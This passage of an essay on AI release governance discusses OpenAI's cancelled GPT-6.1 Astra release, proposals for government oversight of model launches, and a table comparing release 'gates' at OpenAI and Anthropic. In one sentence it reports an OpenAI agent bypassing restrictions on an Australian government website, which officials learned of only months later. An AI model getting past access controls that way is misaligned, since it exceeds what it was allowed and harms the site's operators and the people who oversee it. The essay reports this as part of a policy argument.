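Jackson, writing for the AI policy publication *Transformer*, thinks OpenAI was probably right to cancel the release and deserves credit for it, but mainly argues that no private company should have made that decision. A company earns money from having the best model on the market, and one that holds back may lose customers to a rival that doesn't. Even if OpenAI continues to behave well, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI business have strong reasons to release whatever they have to catch up.

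One of OpenAI's agents bypassed restrictions on an Australian government website in June, but officials there learned of it only in September. The public has to trust the company's account of what its models did, and this delay is another reason for caution.

Some people suspected OpenAI had cancelled the release to make its technology sound impressively dangerous. Jackson doubts this, because many people in the industry sincerely believe in the risks and because investors had recently reacted badly to safety news. A company preparing to go public would be taking a considerable risk to get attention.

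A government would have to decide well and quickly, which would be difficult in practice. OpenAI's staff knew the model, could run new tests overnight and could cancel a launch without a hearing. The UK institute found serious problems in GPT-6 Astra, but published them only after the public had been using the model for more than three weeks. To control releases, such a body would need access to models beforehand, the legal power to block releases and enough staff to keep up. It would also make mistakes. If it held back a model that finds software flaws, the people defending hospitals and power grids would have to wait for it too.

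More than 1,100 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta signed an open letter asking the US government to help build a mechanism for slowing the most advanced AI development if necessary. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter. But in late September President Trump told reporters that the United States would not be "putting on brakes", although he had just agreed with China to share information about AI's dangers. Companies can't easily agree among themselves to slow down either. According to TechSpot, Sam Altman helped trigger an antitrust lawsuit when he supported a call by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to slow down.

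A government could start with a smaller role by requiring companies to write down their release standard before testing a model and to send the results to an independent body before launch. The company would still decide whether to release the model, but it could no longer change the standard after seeing the results without someone noticing.

### Why some gates held

Anthropic kept the gates whose requirements it could meet by itself within weeks or months, and removed the one that might have stopped its work indefinitely.

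| Decision | Could the company meet the requirement alone? | How it dealt with the evidence | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 trial in India, 2022 | Yes, by asking for approval | The board did not review it beforehand | Users received the model |
| Claude Opus 4, May 2025 | Yes, after narrowing the security standard | Treated a possible danger as a real one | Launch with stronger safeguards |
| Anthropic's higher safety levels, February 2026 | Probably not | Cited the ambiguity as one reason for change | End of the promise to pause |
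| GPT-6 Astra, August and September 2026 | Yes, in its own judgement | Slowed down before it was certain | Launch after four weeks, with limits |
| GPT-6.1 Astra, September 2026 | Not by the October date | Found it worse than the previous model | No release |

How a company handles doubt seems to matter nearly as much. Both Anthropic in 2025 and OpenAI in August 2026 acted once they could not rule out a danger. If Anthropic had waited for proof, it would have launched Claude Opus 4 without its filters, and nine months later it still had no conclusive evidence. A rule that allows a launch unless someone proves danger favors launching whenever the evidence is unclear, and current tests leave a great deal of doubt.

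Preparation also helped. Anthropic had described its safeguards months in advance, and OpenAI had been strengthening its protections against hacking with each model since February 2026. A gate can prompt such work only if staff know early what they will have to show. This is a reason to set requirements in advance, even if some later prove wrong.

Finally, the gates that held had the support of the people who could have overruled them. Anthropic's leaders had written the rule they followed, and OpenAI's leaders acted under close scrutiny from investigators, journalists and future shareholders. In India, the people running the trial did not ask the reviewers, and by Kokotajlo's account the reviewers did not object when they found out.

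Five decisions at three companies are too few to separate these influences, and companies have more reason to publicise a model they held back than one they released but should have held back. The cancelled release was also an unusually favourable case, because OpenAI had a successful new model to sell instead. A much harder test would be a model that failed by a similar margin when a competitor was ahead and the company had nothing else to offer.
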